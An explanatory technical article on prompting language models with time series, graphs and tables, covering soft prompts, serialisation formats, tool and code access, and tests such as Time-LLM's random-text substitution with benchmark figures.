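# Prompting language models on time series, graphs and other structured data: how far prompts steer, and what they explain

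## How does a language model take in numbers and graphs, and what counts as a prompt?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers and companies now also apply them to other kinds of data, such as hourly readings from an electricity transformer, heart traces, networks of papers that cite one another, and tables of products. A prompt, in the everyday sense, is what a user writes to tell the model what to do. This is straightforward for a document, because the instruction and the material are both language, but it is much less clear what an instruction can do with a column of sensor readings. The word "prompt" now also covers things that nobody can read, such as lists of vectors learned during training.

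Researchers studying these systems tend to claim that the prompt guides the model on the data, that it helps explain how the model works, or both. Judging either claim requires knowing something about what the model receives, which differs a good deal from system to system.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model works on vectors. A program called a tokeniser cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. In Llama2-7b, an open model from Meta, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. The rest of the model works the same way wherever a vector came from, so engineers can skip the table and supply their own vectors. Many methods in this field do this.

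The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention carries information from one position in the sequence to another. Each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, defines the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

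where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for that position is the average of the values under those weights. In models that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and to what stands before it. A prompt at the front of the input can therefore affect everything behind it, and it does so through the keys and values that it supplies.

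### Text prompts, soft prompts, prefixes and adapters

A text prompt is an instruction or description in ordinary words. In an example from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), putting "Barack" first makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama" without changing any of its weights. For structured data, it helps to distinguish two kinds of text. A static prompt is the same for every example in a dataset ("predict the next 96 hours"), while sample-specific text describes a single example ("a storm cut the power at noon").

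The survey *From Time Series Analysis to Question Answering* (2025) also distinguishes natural language that does not derive from the time series, such as instructions and domain knowledge, from a series converted into symbols. Under this distinction, "0.50, 0.61" is data and "predict the next value" is a prompt, though the model receives both as tokens. A sentence like "the overall trend is downward" is harder to classify, because it is written in ordinary words but a program may have computed it from the numbers.

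A soft prompt consists of trained vectors instead of words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) embed an input of $n$ tokens as a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows and put a second matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows in front of it. They feed the combined matrix $[P_e; X_e]$ to a pretrained model whose weights are frozen, meaning they don't change during training. Gradient descent adjusts only the numbers in $P_e$ to raise the probability of the correct answer. A soft prompt can use any point in the embedding space, not just the vectors in the model's embedding table that a text prompt has to use. For the largest model they used, which has 11 billion parameters, five prompt vectors contain 20,480 trained numbers.

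In prefix tuning, Li and Liang place trained vectors in front of the sequence at every layer of the network, and later positions attend to them as if they were tokens. The method adds rows to $K$ and $V$ in each layer's attention formula and trains those rows, which amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. One of the two tasks in the original paper was to describe a table in words, with the table written out as, for instance, "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop".

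An adapter is not a prompt, though it often sits in systems that people describe as prompted. It is a small trainable module that engineers add to a frozen model to fit it to a task. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, write the usual form as

$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

An adapter module takes a vector $h$ inside the network, compresses it to fewer dimensions with $W_{\text{down}}$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, expands the output with $W_{\text{up}}$ and adds the result to $h$. Training changes only the two matrices. The term "adapter" can also refer to trained layers at a model's input or output. If a system combines a text prompt with a trained input layer, its good results may come from the layer rather than the prompt. A related technique, LoRA, adds trained low-rank matrices to the model's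 own weight matrices, so a model with LoRA is not strictly frozen, even though its original weights are preserved.

### Serialisation: writing the data out

A small time series and a small graph can show what reaches the model. The series is six hourly readings: 0.50, 0.61, 0.74, 0.70, 0.57, 0.48. The graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, has four nodes. A pump feeds a valve, the valve feeds a tank, the tank returns water to the pump, and a sensor monitors the tank. *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a graph like this one, with words attached to its nodes and edges, a text-attributed graph.

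Serialisation means writing such data out as text. For the series, the plainest version is the list just given. Tokenisers disagree about it, however. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, point out that one model may receive 0.61 as the four tokens "0", ".", "6", "1" and another as the three tokens "0", ".", "61". *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a format that forces a uniform split: it fixes the number of decimals, drops the decimal point and puts a space between digits. The six readings then become

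```
0 5 0 , 0 6 1 , 0 7 4 , 0 7 0 , 0 5 7 , 0 4 8
```

For the graph, one common format is a pair of lists, nodes first and edges after. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, use it, and under their conventions the example reads

```
node_id,node_attr
0,pump
1,valve
2,tank
3,sensor
src,edge_attr,dst
0,feeds,1
1,feeds,2
2,returns to,0
3,monitors,2
```

*Lost in Serialization* (2025) shows other ways to write a single graph, including JSON and Python code. Numbering the tank 0 and the pump 2 would produce another text for the same four nodes, and such choices can change a model's answer.

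### Projection: putting vectors where words would go

A system can also compute vectors from the data and insert them into the input alongside the word embeddings. *A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the text and vector approaches text-visible and embedding-visible adaptation. For graphs, *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them graph-textualising and graph-tokenising models. *Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches by keeping the digits in place as tokens but replacing their embeddings with vectors built from wavelet coefficients.

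To project a time series, Jin and colleagues' forecasting system Time-LLM first rescales it to mean zero and standard deviation one, which turns the six readings into roughly −1.04, 0.10, 1.46, 1.04, −0.31 and −1.25. It then cuts the series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive readings. If patches are three readings long and start three readings apart, the series yields one patch for the rise, one for the fall and one from padding at the end. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector.

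Time-LLM learns a set of text prototypes, each a mixture of the word embeddings in the model's vocabulary. It uses 1,000 prototypes for long-term forecasting and 100 for short-term. Each patch then attends to the prototypes by the formula given earlier, with the patch supplying the query and the prototypes supplying the keys and values. Jin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a patch that combines "short up" and "steady down", and they argue that this keeps the patch in the space where the language model was trained. The method does not guarantee this, because trained linear layers transform the prototypes before they are blended and transform the blend afterwards, so the resulting vector need not lie near any actual word's embedding.

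A text prompt precedes the patches and contains a description of the dataset, a task instruction and some statistics of the input. Only the statistics change from one input to the next. For the example, they would give a minimum of 0.48, a maximum of 0.74, a median of 0.59 and a downward trend, together with the time lags at which the series best matches itself. Such text can be coarse. Time-LLM determines the trend by adding up the differences between consecutive readings, which always gives the last reading minus the first. Here the result is −0.02, so the trend is labelled "downward" even though the series climbs steeply before falling back.

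The frozen model, Llama-7B by default, receives the embeddings of an English paragraph followed by three patch vectors. The system discards the outputs at the prompt positions, joins those at the patch positions into one vector, and passes it through a trained linear layer that outputs the future values as numbers rather than text. The prompt can therefore influence the forecast only to the extent that the patch positions attend to it. Training changes the input and output layers, which have fewer than 6.6 million parameters by the paper's count. Researchers disagree about whether the paragraph's meaning affects the forecast.

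G-Retriever, which He and colleagues built to answer questions about text-attributed graphs, does something similar for a graph. If the graph is large, it first compares the question with the text of every node and edge, then selects a connected subgraph through an optimisation that favours relevant parts and penalises each edge. The pump graph is small enough to use whole. A separate language model turns the text of each node and edge into a vector, and a graph encoder updates the node vectors by mixing in those of their neighbours. If messages travel both ways along an edge, the first layer adds information about the valve, the pump and the sensor to the tank's vector, but the sensor's vector gains information only about the tank. After four layers, the system averages the node vectors into one. A small neural network, the projector, maps this average to a vector as wide as a word embedding,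 which is the graph token.

Llama2-7b, again frozen, receives the graph token, then the full node and edge lists printed above, then the question. Training changes the encoder and the projector. Two features of this design make it harder to judge the token's effect. First, the model gets the graph twice, as a single vector and as text. Second, as *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) points out, the encoder never receives the question, so the token depends on the question only through the choice of subgraph. The pump graph involves no such choice, so its token is the same whether the user asks about the tank or the sensor.

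### Tools and code: leaving the data outside

The data can also stay outside the model, which queries it by writing code. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) loads the series into a table in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A program runs the model's code and adds the output to the model's input. For the six readings, the model would receive a question and access to the table. If its code computed the maximum, it would receive the text "0.74".

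Graph tools work the same way. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the prompt describes functions such as count_nodes, neighbors and has_edge, and the model can make up to six calls. For the pump graph, the line "CALL degree(2)" would return "REPORT degree: 3", the number of edges at the tank. The prompt also describes the graph, so the model can answer without calling a function. *GraphChain* (2025) offers functions from NetworkX, a Python graph library, as tools.

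Rechtorík and colleagues compared three arrangements on multiple-choice questions about time series. On the 746 questions of a benchmark called TimeSeriesExam, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Numbers in the prompt | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| qwen3-next-80b | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |

Random guessing would score 40.1%. Each model did best with both the raw numbers and code, but code alone helped one model and hurt the other, so the benefit depends on how well the model programs. A limit on output length also explains some of the gap, because it cut off 26.8% of gpt-oss-120b's answers when the model had only the raw numbers, compared with 4.2% when it had only code.

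The wording of a request can still change the answer when a language model has tools. *GDS Agent for Graph Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), which connects language models to the algorithms of a graph database, reports that GPT-4o answered one question differently under two wordings. In another case, GPT-4o used the right algorithm but answered 8 where Anthropic's Opus answered 2, because GPT-4o had set up the graph so that stored links counted more than once.

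### Steering, explaining and the substitution test

Jin and colleagues make claims about both control and mechanism for Time-LLM, and the two need separate evidence. The claim about control is that the prompt "directs the transformation of reprogrammed input patches". They also examine which words the prototypes relate to and conclude that the prototypes "learn to summarize language cues", which is a claim about mechanism.

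A prompt steers a model if changing the prompt's content changes the output accordingly. If the word "downward" steers Time-LLM, for example, replacing it with "upward" should raise the forecast. A prompt explains the model's behaviour if its content, or a translation of it into words, matches what produces the output. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. A soft prompt can steer well and explain nothing, since gradient descent selects its vectors for their effect, whether or not people can read them. A readable text prompt may have no effect if trained layers produce the output without relying on it.

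Good accuracy cannot settle either question. Even if the forecast for the six readings is accurate, the sentence about the trend may have contributed nothing, because the patches already contain the fall and the input layer has trained on many similar series. The usual check is a substitution test, which replaces the prompt with a random, shuffled, average or constant one and measures what changes. For Time-LLM, the replacement could be random words of the same total length or the statistics of another series. For G-Retriever, it could be the token of an unrelated graph, with the text unchanged.

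The result depends on how the test is done. A random vector may be very different from the inputs the frozen model was trained on, which alone could spoil the output, so accuracy could fall even if the original token carried no useful information. The average of many real tokens, or a real token from the wrong graph, is a fairer substitute. G-Retriever's text already lists every edge of the pump graph, so if swapping the token leaves the answers intact, the token is unnecessary alongside the text but may still carry information. Swapping the prompt in a trained system shows what that system relies on, while training a new system on nonsense prompts shows whether the prompt's meaning was ever needed.

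Researchers can also find information inside a model and wrongly assume that it affects the output. They look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If a probe can tell from the activations whether the four-node graph contains a cycle, that information is decodable, but the model uses it only if changing it in the activations changes the output. A model might encode the cycle and still answer "yes" only because most graphs in its training data had one.

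A language model may leave data unused even when it could access it with a single line of code. In Rechtorík and colleagues' code-only setup, 6.4% of answers were not based on code. A second language model, acting as judge, attributed about half of these to guessing from the question's wording. Accuracy across all the answers without code fell to about 42%.

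## What is lost when structured data is written out as text?

Writing structured data out as text often loses no information. A short program can rebuild a graph from a list of its edges, for example. But a language model receives that list as a sequence of tokens, and facts that were plain in the original can become hard to use in that form. Information is lost when whoever prepares the prompt rounds the numbers or cuts data that does not fit. A better model can cope with awkward text but cannot recover data that the prompt left out.

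A table runs into the same trouble as a series or a graph. This one lists three water tanks, with vertical bars between the columns:

```
tank | litres | serviced
north | 980 | 2025-11-03
south | 1200 | 2026-01-20
east | 15400 | 2025-08-14
```

### Numbers cut into pieces

GPT-style tokenisers cut a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The number 980 stays whole, 1200 becomes "120" and "0", 15400 becomes "154" and "00", and the year 2025 becomes "202" and "5". The first token of 15400 could also mean 154, and only the length of the next token shows that the number is larger. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes such fragments as obscuring the positions that arithmetic and reasoning about dates depend on.

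Cutting from the right would give "15" and "400", the thousands and the units. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that this change, or splitting every number into single digits, improved arithmetic. Commas can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did at least as well with correctly placed commas as with plain digits, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted numbers.

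Models split numbers into tokens differently, so one prompt can become quite different inputs. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split 347 into three tokens, while Llama 3 keeps it as one, according to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. Of the 120 papers on numerical reasoning they surveyed, 83 compared models from both groups without mentioning this difference.

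The tokeniser also determines how much of a number the model must write in one step, which matters when the answer is a forecast in digits. To separate this effect from the effect on the input, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order so that carrying runs from left to right. They independently varied whether the models read and wrote single digits or whole numbers. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever form they read, while models that wrote whole numbers often failed to converge. The input still made some difference among the best checkpoints that wrote whole numbers, where those that read digits got 98.9% of sums right and those that read whole numbers got 85.3%. These are tiny models trained on a single task, so the size of the effect in a large pretrained model is unknown.

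A token that stands for a whole number still carries some information about its digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained linear probes on the embeddings of number tokens in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7.

Small changes in value can also become large changes in text. When a reading falls from 0.500 to 0.499, every digit after the decimal point changes. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that continue a series written as digits. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves perfectly, but its error grew sharply when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. On a collection of real series, similar noise raised the mean absolute error from 0.72 to 1.03 for Llama 3 8B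 and from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-4. The error of a linear model fitted only to the same input stayed at 0.71.

Park and colleagues suspect that the token encoding is the cause, but they did not isolate its effect, and the same noise did not hurt Llama 2 7B's performance. A bad forecast also doesn't prove that the digits gave the model too little information, because a probe can sometimes recover information from the model's activations that is missing from its answers.

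One workaround is to simplify the numbers before giving them to the model. *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) rescales each reading to an integer from 00 to 99 and gives every digit its own token. This makes the text uniform, but readings that round to the same integer become identical.

### An order that the data does not have

The rows of the tank table can go in any order, and so can the edges of a graph, but writing them as text means choosing one. The pump graph from the previous section has four nodes and four edges. Its nodes can be numbered in 24 ways and its edges listed in 24 ways, so the same graph can be written as 576 different texts. Because no position can attend to later ones, the model processes the first edge without information from the others. An ideal reader would give the same answer for all 576 texts.

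A language model's performance can depend on the order in which a graph is written out. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling nodes and edges could move a model's performance between strong and nearly random. Firooz and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy drops as related facts move farther apart in the text. Fine-tuning is not a sure remedy, since Herbst and colleagues (2025) found that it can make a model more sensitive to such changes.

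Distance matters for tables too. In the tank table, the word "litres" appears only once, at the top, so each row is farther from its header than the row before. JSON would repeat the header beside every value, as in `{"tank": "east", "litres": 15400}`, but this makes the text longer.

Format and order are separate choices, though experiments often change both at once. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) varies them separately for knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object. It uses seven formats, including prose, tables with vertical bars and several machine-readable notations. Each format appears in five orders, including alphabetical order, random order and one that puts the chain of facts behind the answer first.

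### How much the choice of encoding matters

*Talk like a Graph*, by Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2024), made graph encoding a subject of study in its own right. They compared several ways of describing a graph, such as edge lists, lists of neighbours and narratives, and showed that the choice affects how well a language model answers questions about the graph. Their questions were simple, such as how many edges a graph has or whether it contains a cycle, and they became a standard benchmark.

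Xu and colleagues have since run a broader comparison. Their benchmark, GT Bench, covers 24 classical graph problems and presents each graph in four ways: as prose, as templated text with keywords and indentation, as an adjacency matrix, and as a list of each node's neighbours. For the pump graph, with rows and columns in the order pump, valve, tank, sensor, the matrix is

```
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
1 0 0 0
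0 0 1 0
```

where a 1 marks an edge from the row's node to the column's node. This takes sixteen entries for four edges, and it drops the words "feeds", "returns to" and "monitors". For five of the eight models, the best and worst formats over the whole benchmark were:

| Model | Best format | Worst format | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | templated text (44.9%) | matrix (38.8%) | 6.1 |
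| GPT-4o | neighbour list (47.6%) | templated text (43.7%) | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | neighbour list (71.3%) | matrix (62.1%) | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | matrix (82.5%) | templated text (80.6%) | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | neighbour list (90.2%) | prose (87.4%) | 2.8 |

No format is best for every model. The choice of format matters most for models of middling ability and much less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from early 2025. Xu and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models they tested are sensitive to format, but they ran each configuration only once, so a gap of two or three points between formats is weak evidence for this.

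The differences between formats are larger on single problems than in these averages. When models had to tell whether two nodes of a sparse graph are connected, their average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. The best format also tends to suit the task. Matrices did well on dense graphs, where they show every possible pair of nodes, and templated text did well on trees, where the indentation resembles the hierarchy. When models had to find the largest fully connected group in a dense graph, they averaged 38.6% with a matrix and 22.1% with templated text.

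When all four formats were supplied together, GPT-4o's score fell to 40.3%, lower than with any single format, and Phi-4's fell to 34.6%. The combined prompt was three to four times as long and contained no new information.

Xu and colleagues had more success with a small trained component that picks a format for each problem. This component and a second one that breaks the solution into steps together raised Phi-4's score from 53.5% to 69.1% on the easier part of the benchmark. In their ablation on that part, the second component added 7.0 points to what format selection achieved alone.

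### Text that outgrows the prompt

A serialised table grows with the number of cells, and an edge list grows with the number of edges. An adjacency matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes, so forty nodes need 1,600 entries. When nodes carry text, neighbourhoods grow faster still. If a web page links to 18 others, and each of those links to 17 more, a description of everything within two links has to include 324 other pages.

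Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts*, measured this on several real networks. Their task was node classification, which means assigning a node to a category, such as the subject of a paper or the type of a product. A zero-hop prompt contains only the node's own text, a one-hop prompt adds its neighbours, and a two-hop prompt adds the neighbours' neighbours. The average number of tokens per question was:

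| Network | Zero-hop prompt | One-hop prompt | Two-hop prompt | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reddit (social network) | 1,762 | 10,300 | 42,100 | 14,900 |
| photo (products) | 3,000 | 36,100 | 104,700 | 41,500 |
| wiki-cs (Wikipedia pages) | 30,200 | 202,500 | 1,157,000 | 57,100 |

Their main model, OpenAI's o4-mini, accepts 200,000 tokens. On wiki-cs, the average one-hop prompt exceeds that limit, and the average two-hop prompt exceeds even a million tokens. Using code takes about a twentieth as many tokens on this dataset, because the model retrieves only the data it queries.

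Researchers who rely on prompts have to leave out some of the data. To fit real networks into the context, *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) keeps at most five randomly chosen neighbours per hop and cuts each node's text to 50 words. A model may fail on such a prompt because the decisive neighbour was left out, even if it reasoned well about the graph it was given.

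### Prompts, tools and code on the same networks

Finkelshtein and colleagues gave the model three ways to access the data. With prompting, it received the neighbourhood as text. With tools, it could call fixed functions that return a node's neighbours, text or known label. A larger set of tools could also return everything at a given distance. With code, it wrote short pandas commands over a table with one row per node.

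Code can reduce how much text a model has to read, as one recorded run shows. The model had to classify a paper called "A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-Shop Scheduling". It fetched the title, guessed the category, and then used one line of code to fetch the labels of the paper's neighbours without their text. Four of the five known labels were "Reinforcement Learning", and the model gave that answer.

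The next table gives o4-mini's accuracy with the best version of each approach. For photo and wiki-cs, the prompt versions include one in which the model first summarised distant neighbours.

| Network | Best prompt | Best tool set | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cora (papers) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| pubmed (papers) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| cornell (web pages) | 84.2% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| wisconsin (web pages) | 91.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
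| photo (products) | 86.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| wiki-cs (Wikipedia pages) | 81.7% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

Code has the best overall record, but its lead is often small. Finkelshtein and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms prompting on networks with long texts. On wiki-cs, however, the summarising prompt comes within half a point of code, whose result has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On the instagram network, code reached 56.4%, while always naming the most common category would have scored 65.1%. Code was also no faster. A question about photo took 128 seconds with code and 125 with a two-hop prompt. Its clearest advantage is that it still works when the full prompt is too long for the model. Code kept this advantage with larger models, including GPT-5, for which the two-hop prompt was too long on both photo and wiki-cs.

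Part of code's advantage is that it can read any row of the table, including the labels of nodes with no link to the one in question, whereas a prompt contains only the neighbourhood that its author selected. In a test on shortest paths in artificial graphs of 50 nodes, code made no errors, while the two-hop prompt failed on every path length above two. The prompt never contained the whole graph, so the result does not show whether a model can find a path in text.

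The same researchers also shuffled the links at random and left each node's text alone. On cora, accuracy with the two-hop prompt fell from 83.4% to 44.5%, well below the 64.2% the model achieved from the paper's own title. Code's accuracy also fell, from 85.2% to 56.5%. The model clearly uses neighbours it receives as text, and false neighbours mislead it.

### Poor text or poor reasoning?

The largest gap between reasoning in words and using code comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*. On the benchmark from *Talk like a Graph*, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.3% when it reasoned in words, and their code-based method, Simple-RTC, scored 99.9%. They name GPT-4o-mini as the base model for both results, although they describe designing the algorithm as a job for a strong reasoning model.

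Simple-RTC works in four steps. The model first restates the problem without its data and specifies an input format. It then writes a program that extracts the data from the original text by pattern matching. Next it designs an algorithm in pseudocode, and finally it turns the pseudocode into Python. The results differ greatly from task to task:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini in words | Simple-RTC |
|---|---|---|
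| Count the nodes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Count the edges | 45.6% | 100.0% |
| Count one node's edges | 54.6% | 99.8% |
| Find a cycle | 92.6% | 99.0% |
| Shortest path | 45.6% | 100.0% |
| Count the triangles | 14.4% | 100.0% |

The extraction program starts from the same text, so the text must have contained everything needed for the answer. The loss therefore occurred inside the model, while it read the graph or carried out the steps. The weakest results are on tasks that require keeping a tally or checking many combinations, which a program does without error. Hu and colleagues blame the many repeated and backtracking steps a model must write out when it imitates an algorithm in words.

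This is good evidence against verbal calculation by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but much weaker evidence against reasoning in words generally. Other models given the same kind of text did far better. The best earlier language-based results on the same benchmark averaged 90.2%. On GT Bench, o3-mini scored 98.7% on the easier part, where models answer without code, and 75.1% on the harder part.

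Code also has limits. Hu and colleagues collected 239 harder problems from programming competitions that no standard algorithm solves directly. GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3% of them in words and 33.7% with Simple-RTC. Using stronger models in the design step raised the score further, so the choice of algorithm still depends on the model's reasoning. On a corrected set of questions about whether a path can visit every node exactly once, GPT-4o-mini did better in words (68.0%) than with code (42.3%).

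More recent models follow graphs in text much better, though they still do worse on longer prompts. The GraphWalks benchmark tests whether a model can run breadth-first search, which explores a graph one layer of neighbours at a time, on a graph written into a long prompt. For prompts under 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists GPT-5.2 at 94.0%. R&D World reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% at 256,000 tokens and 45.4% at a million. It also gives 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but notes that Anthropic pooled lengths from 256,000 to a million tokens, so that score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's.

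On SnorkelGraph, another test of graph reasoning, GPT-5.4 scores 84.5%, o4-mini 75% and GPT-4.1 63%, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The newest of all these models date from spring 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the scores don't show the current limit.

### Training a model on graph text

If the text contains the graph, training might teach a model to use it. Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Less is More* on Phi-4-mini, a model with about four billion parameters. They generated 12,000 training questions on graphs of 20 to 100 nodes, asking for the number of nodes, the number of edges leaving a node, and whether one node can reach another by depth-first or breadth-first search. For each training answer, a program filled in a template with worked steps, such as the queue of nodes still to visit.

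They compared four ways of training. The first was LoRA, and the second was P-Tuning, which trains a soft prompt that is the same for every graph and leaves the model frozen. Both methods receive the graph as text. The third method replaces the list of edges with graph tokens from a trained encoder, and the fourth supplies graph tokens and the full text together. The researchers then tested all four on new graphs, some within the size range of the training data and some larger:

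| Method | Breadth-first search, 20–100 nodes | Breadth-first search, 140–160 nodes | Edges leaving a node, 20–100 nodes | Edges leaving a node, 140–160 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| P-Tuning | 98.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| Graph tokens | 97.2% | 27.0% | 76.2% | 15.8% |
| Graph tokens and text | 98.8% | 76.2% | 99.2% | 87.4% |

With three worked examples in the prompt and no training, the model correctly answered 29.0% of the questions about edges leaving a node on graphs in the smaller range. P-Tuning raised this to 99.6% without changing the model's weights, so the frozen model could already use the text. In preliminary experiments, neither P-Tuning nor graph tokens learned the tasks without the worked steps. Accuracy with graph tokens fell sharply on larger graphs, partly because the encoder had never been trained on edges on any node beyond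 the hundredth.

The trained models did worse on unfamiliar questions. Even the LoRA model scored only 34.8% when asked whether a graph has a cycle through a given node, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models often searched correctly but failed to stop when they returned to the starting node, so they never reached an answer. After 30 more examples of each new task, the LoRA model reached 99.4% on this question. A new LoRA model trained only on those examples reached 78.0%, so some of the earlier training carried over. P-Tuning reached only 43.6% after the same extra examples.

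Shirai and colleagues also tried logic puzzles that can be turned into graphs, where statements like "every greton is not smart" become edges. When they converted the puzzles into the format used in training, the LoRA model solved 99.8%, compared with 60.8% for P-Tuning and 47.0% for the untrained model. When the untrained model instead converted the puzzles into a different format, the LoRA model's score fell to 77.4%. The experiment does not show how much of that drop came from mistakes in the conversion and how much from the unfamiliar encoding.

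## Does the meaning of a prompt improve a time series forecast?

Time-LLM feeds a paragraph of English into the frozen model along with the patch vectors. If the system forecasts well, the meaning of the prompt may have helped, but any other words might have worked as well, or the trained layers might have done as well without a prompt.

Jin and colleagues, who built Time-LLM, tested the prompt by deleting it. One of their datasets, ETTh1, contains hourly readings of load and oil temperature from an electricity transformer. For forecasts of the next 96 hours, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 0.362 with the prompt and 0.398 without it. Deleting only the description of the dataset gave an error of 0.402, slightly worse than deleting the whole prompt, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

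The patches attend to the tokens before them, so deleting a prompt also removes keys and values they would have used, regardless of what the words meant. A better test keeps a prompt in place and changes its content.

### Nonsense in place of the prompt

Niu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran two such tests on Time-LLM in *Understanding the Role of Textual Prompts in LLM for Time Series Forecasting*. The first replaces the designed prompt with random text that contains no dataset description, task instruction or statistics. The text is filler that refers to itself. It includes "useless words such as this is LLM" and ends with "This maybe enough!"

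The second test concerns the text prototypes, which Time-LLM makes by mixing the language model's word embeddings. Niu and colleagues replaced the table of embeddings with random numbers, scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the real ones, so the patches attend to mixtures of vectors that correspond to no words. The comparison is slightly uneven because training can adjust the random numbers, while the real embeddings stay fixed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the table has about 39 million entries, so the random version has far more trainable parameters.

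With the 12-layer GPT-2 as the frozen model, the errors 96 steps ahead were:

| Dataset | Designed prompt | Random text | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.387 |
| ETTm1 (transformer, every 15 minutes) | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.309 |
| Weather | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.152 |
| Traffic (road occupancy) | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Electricity (customers' consumption) | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

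Niu and colleagues also tested forecasts 192 steps ahead. Across all ten comparisons, random text had lower error than the designed prompt in seven, higher error in two, and the same error in one. With the first eight layers of Llama, random text did slightly better on ETTh1 and slightly worse in the other four comparisons. No difference exceeds about 4%. For these small models, the designed prompt has no advantage over random text.

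The second row of the table needs a correction. Niu and colleagues label it ETTh2, another electricity transformer dataset, but the errors for the designed prompt exactly match those that Jin and colleagues published for ETTm1. The designed prompt's other results on transformer datasets also match the published ones, so Niu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the system again. Comparing one team's published figures with another team's new runs can hide or create small differences.

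This matters more for the full 32-layer Llama, which Jin and colleagues use by default. Niu and colleagues write in an appendix that random text outperforms the standard prompt by 3.2% on this model. That figure matches only the comparison with the prompt that lacks the dataset description (an error of 0.389 for random text against 0.402). Random text did worse than the complete prompt in all four cases, by 4% to 14%. However, Niu and colleagues had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits for the random-text runs, which alone could have raised the error.

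A third set of numbers helps to judge the gap. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran Time-LLM again with its original code and settings. Their errors for the same system and prompt were higher than the published ones:

| Full Llama | ETTh1, 96 steps | ETTh1, 192 steps | ETTm1, 96 steps | ETTm1, 192 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
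| Designed prompt, as published (Jin and colleagues) | 0.362 | 0.398 | 0.272 | 0.310 |
| Designed prompt, run again (Tan and colleagues) | 0.376 | 0.407 | 0.291 | 0.341 |
| No prompt (Jin and colleagues) | 0.398 | 0.423 | 0.298 | 0.339 |
| Random text, 4-bit weights (Niu and colleagues) | 0.389 | 0.414 | 0.311 | 0.350 |

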